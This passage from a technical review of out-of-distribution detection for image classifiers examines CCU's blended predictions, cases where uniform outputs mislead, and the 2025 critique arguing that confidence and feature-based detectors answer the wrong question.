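Liu and colleagues conclude that the best overall prediction is CCU's blend, which weights the network's answer by the probability that the input is in-distribution. Their proof assumes that no input can belong to both sources, so the weight is always 0 or 1 and there is nothing to blend. When the sources overlap, as they do in CCU, the blend is not quite optimal. With ten classes, a weight of 0.5, and a network that is certain and would be right if the input were in-distribution, the blend gives the top class 55% and each of the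 others 5%, for a worst expected score of 0.725. Giving the top class 50% and each of the others 5.6% lowers this to 0.722. At weights of 0.1 or less, the prediction with the best worst case is exactly 10% for every class, which the blend only approaches. The difference is small, but someone who accepts the worst-case argument should be a little more cautious than CCU.

### When uniform is the wrong answer

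The worst case is a poor guide if one knows something about the labels. Suppose 70% of animals are dogs, 20% cats and 10% horses, and that this also holds for unfamiliar photographs. Predicting those frequencies gives an expected Brier score of 0.46, compared with 0.67 for a uniform guess. Even partial knowledge helps, and the theorem behind the proof by Liu and colleagues supports choosing the most even prediction consistent with it. If one knows only that at least half the animals are dogs, that prediction is 50% dog, 25% cat and 25% horse.

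CCU could accommodate this by replacing $1/K$ with the frequency of each class. Predictions would then approach those frequencies far from the data, by the same proof. But blending in unequal frequencies could change which class has the highest probability, so a bad density model could lower the classifier's accuracy. The frequencies would also have to hold for unfamiliar inputs, and there is little reason to expect 70% of photographs of cars and chimpanzees to be closest to "dog".

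A uniform prediction is also easier to recognize than one that matches the class frequencies. The networks that Kang and colleagues studied tend to fall back on those frequencies by themselves. *Exactness at Inference* considers this more dangerous in one respect than an output that grows without limit, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible, middling value. "70% dog" looks like any other moderately confident prediction, while 33.3% for every class does not.

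A more serious objection is that the classifier may label an unfamiliar input correctly. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that rejecting such an input is a false alarm. It also warns of the opposite error, in which a monitor accepts a wrong prediction because the input resembles the training data. These false alarms cannot happen with classes absent from training, since the classifier has no right answer to give. But the plain CIFAR-10 network in Bui and Liu's tests still labelled 76% of corrupted photographs correctly. If its confidence had also been 76% on each of them, with the rest split evenly among the other classes, its expected Brier score would have been 0.42, compared with 0.90 for a uniform guess (lower is better).

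The handwritten seven with a white speck in the corner was one such false alarm for CCU, and faint noise can cause others. With the eigenvalues assumed earlier for CIFAR-sized images, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every pixel value of a dog photograph moves it by about 158 units, while the guarantee in the two-Gaussian example begins 75 units from the centre. CCU would still classify the photograph as a dog, but with a confidence of about 10%.

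### The 2025 critique

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to the whole practice of detecting unfamiliar inputs with a classifier trained only on familiar ones. Low confidence means the classifier is unsure which label to give, and unusual features mean the input is unusual in the respects the classifier learned to notice. Neither measures the probability that the input came from a different distribution than the training data.

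A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. Its features for dogs and cats overlapped, another case of feature collapse, and a detector using distances between features had an AUC of only 53.7%. Confidence also fails on legitimate inputs. Classifiers are unsure for good reason about ImageNet photographs that show several objects, and confidence-based scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUC of only about 60%.

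Li and colleagues argue that the usual remedies do not address the actual problem. Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about the weights, which shrinks as training data accumulate even though unfamiliar inputs can still occur. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of their tests with new classes, but it lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on shifted images of known classes by over 10%. Adding an extra class for unfamiliar inputs worked only when those inputs were similar to the class's training examples. A network trained to classify keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, detected bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice.

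They illustrate their objection to plain densities with an example in which in-distribution inputs follow a Gaussian of width 1 centred at 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred at 2. Scoring inputs by the exact in-distribution density gives an AUC of 85.5%. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it fit the data badly but raises the AUC to 92.1%, because the score then falls from left to right. The true density ratio, $e^{2-2x}$, also falls from left to right and reaches the same AUC without making the model fit badly. Li and colleagues found the same conflict between fit and detection in real ImageNet features, where deliberately worsening a fitted Gaussian mixture steadily improved its detection.

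The main criticism mostly doesn't apply to CCU and ProoD, because both explicitly estimate the probability that an input is in-distribution, as Li and colleagues say detectors should. The finding about hamsters and mice still applies, because these estimates depend on a sample of unrelated images. Li and colleagues think collecting a representative sample is often unrealistic, for instance for self-driving cars.

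Later work has supported or qualified the critique but has not refuted it. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes its results as complementary. It found that one benchmark's "unfamiliar" images included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised an AUC from 32.6% to 91.1%, so some apparent detector failures are due to errors in the benchmark. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) offers some evidence against the critique. It tested 21 detectors on 56 networks and found that they can tell unfamiliar inputs from legitimate ones that the network misclassifies, so they do more than spot likely errors. However, detectors that rely on confidence did much worse on this comparison, as Li and colleagues would expect.

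That last result is a problem for any method that outputs only a confidence. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives the best strategies for deciding when to abstain and contrasts them with methods that output a single uncertainty score. CCU and ProoD don't have to be used that way, because a system could keep their in-distribution probability separate from the network's answer, as DDU does with its density.
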